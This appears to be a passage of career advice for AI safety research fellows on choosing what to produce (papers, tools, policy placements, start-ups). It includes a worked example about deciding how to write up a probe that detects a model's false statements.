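LASR reduces the risks of aiming for a paper in two ways. Fellows spend a week assessing candidate projects before LASR assigns teams, and LASR accepts a preprint as the final product, so a team can finish a paper without rushing to meet a conference deadline. But a preprint may get no outside criticism, so the team should ask a few people who weren't involved to read the draft.

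Other projects need a different goal:

| Project | Suitable output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on one clear claim | Paper | Reviewers can check the evidence |
| Test or software tool | Working release with instructions, perhaps a short paper | It has to be easy for others to use |
| Mathematical theory | Paper if the main proof is complete, otherwise a public note | A precise open problem can help others |
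| Early conceptual work | Post or talk | Criticism is most useful before the ideas settle |
| Policy | Memo for a particular office, or a placement there | Timing and relationships affect its use |
| New organization | Pilot project and funding plan | Founders need to show that someone wants the service |

Theory projects can lead to a paper in three months, especially when the fellow already has research training. At PIBBSS in 2024, Magdalena Wache completed a full paper on a mathematical framework for cause and effect at different levels of detail. Mateusz Bagiński studied the basic concepts behind minds and agency and published work in progress. It would have made little sense to hold both projects to the same standard, because finding the right question can take all three months of a conceptual project.

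Agustin Martinez Suñé, another 2024 fellow, worked on measurable safety guarantees for AI agents. PIBBSS lists a talk and a website for his project but no paper, and says the fellowship led to a postdoctoral offer from a leading university. His earlier research presumably helped, so a newcomer can't count on a talk leading to a similar offer.

For policy work, Teichman's interviewees thought joining a real process, such as in a congressional office or government agency, was far more valuable than a project done in isolation. He spoke to fewer people about policy, but the reasoning is convincing. Fellows can read about how a law passes, but they learn much more about which official to call, and when, by working alongside people who make those calls. A long academic paper could also come out after the decision it was meant to inform.

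New organizations may be the clearest example of valuable work that publication figures leave out. In its call for applicants to follow the Summer 2025 cohort, MATS said that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in MATS advertising that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". A founder's testimonial is weak evidence of what would have happened without the program, but requiring a paper could have taken time away from starting an organization like Apollo.

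### A decision in week eight

Suppose a fellow is at the end of week 8 of a 12-week summer program. They have trained a probe on a model's internal activity, and it correctly identifies 90% of the model's false statements, but they have tried it on only one model and one dataset. The probe may be detecting falsehood or odd wording that is more common in the false statements.

The fellow has about 160 hours left. If the final talk and other events take 20, that leaves 140 for the project. The figures below are rough guesses about how much more work each option needs.

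| Option | Checks | More experiments | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | 40 hours | None | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| Workshop paper | 60 hours | None | 40 hours | 100 hours |
| Main-conference paper | 60 hours | 100 hours | 80 hours | 240 hours |

All three options start with checks, so the fellow can put off the choice for a week. The fellow should begin with the test most likely to prove the result wrong, which here means a new set of true and false statements with nearly identical wording. They should also ask their mentor and other fellows whether anyone is already working on the idea. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* describes how its writer avoided two dead ends by learning over dinner that other people were already pursuing both ideas.

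**A workshop paper** is best if the probe passes the new test but the fellow has tried it on only one model. It fits in the remaining 140 hours, and the usual late-August deadline for NeurIPS workshops leaves a few days for corrections after the program. The fellow would get a decision in about a month, early enough to mention in PhD applications, and could usually still submit a fuller version to a main conference.

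**A later main-conference submission** is best if the probe also works on other models and someone has time to finish the paper. The fellow needs another 100 hours and has about five weeks between the end of the program and ICLR's deadline. An extension that starts two weeks after the program would provide 120 hours, just enough. A fellow with a new full-time job who can spare 10 hours a week would have only 50, so a teammate would have to do the rest or the paper would have to wait for ICML. Someone also has to be free to answer the reviewers in November.

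**A public report** is best if the probe fails the new test, because other researchers can then avoid the same mistake. It is also best if nobody will be available to revise a paper, or if the result holds and people need it soon, for example because a company is about to rely on a similar probe. The fellow should say which checks they didn't run. If the result would help someone evade a safeguard already in use, they should first report it privately to the people who maintain the safeguard.

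If another group is about to publish the same finding, the fellow should post a preprint as soon as the main checks are done and choose a conference afterward. If the checks are still inconclusive in week 10, the fellow should present the result as preliminary in a report and wait to write the conference paper until they know what the probe detects.
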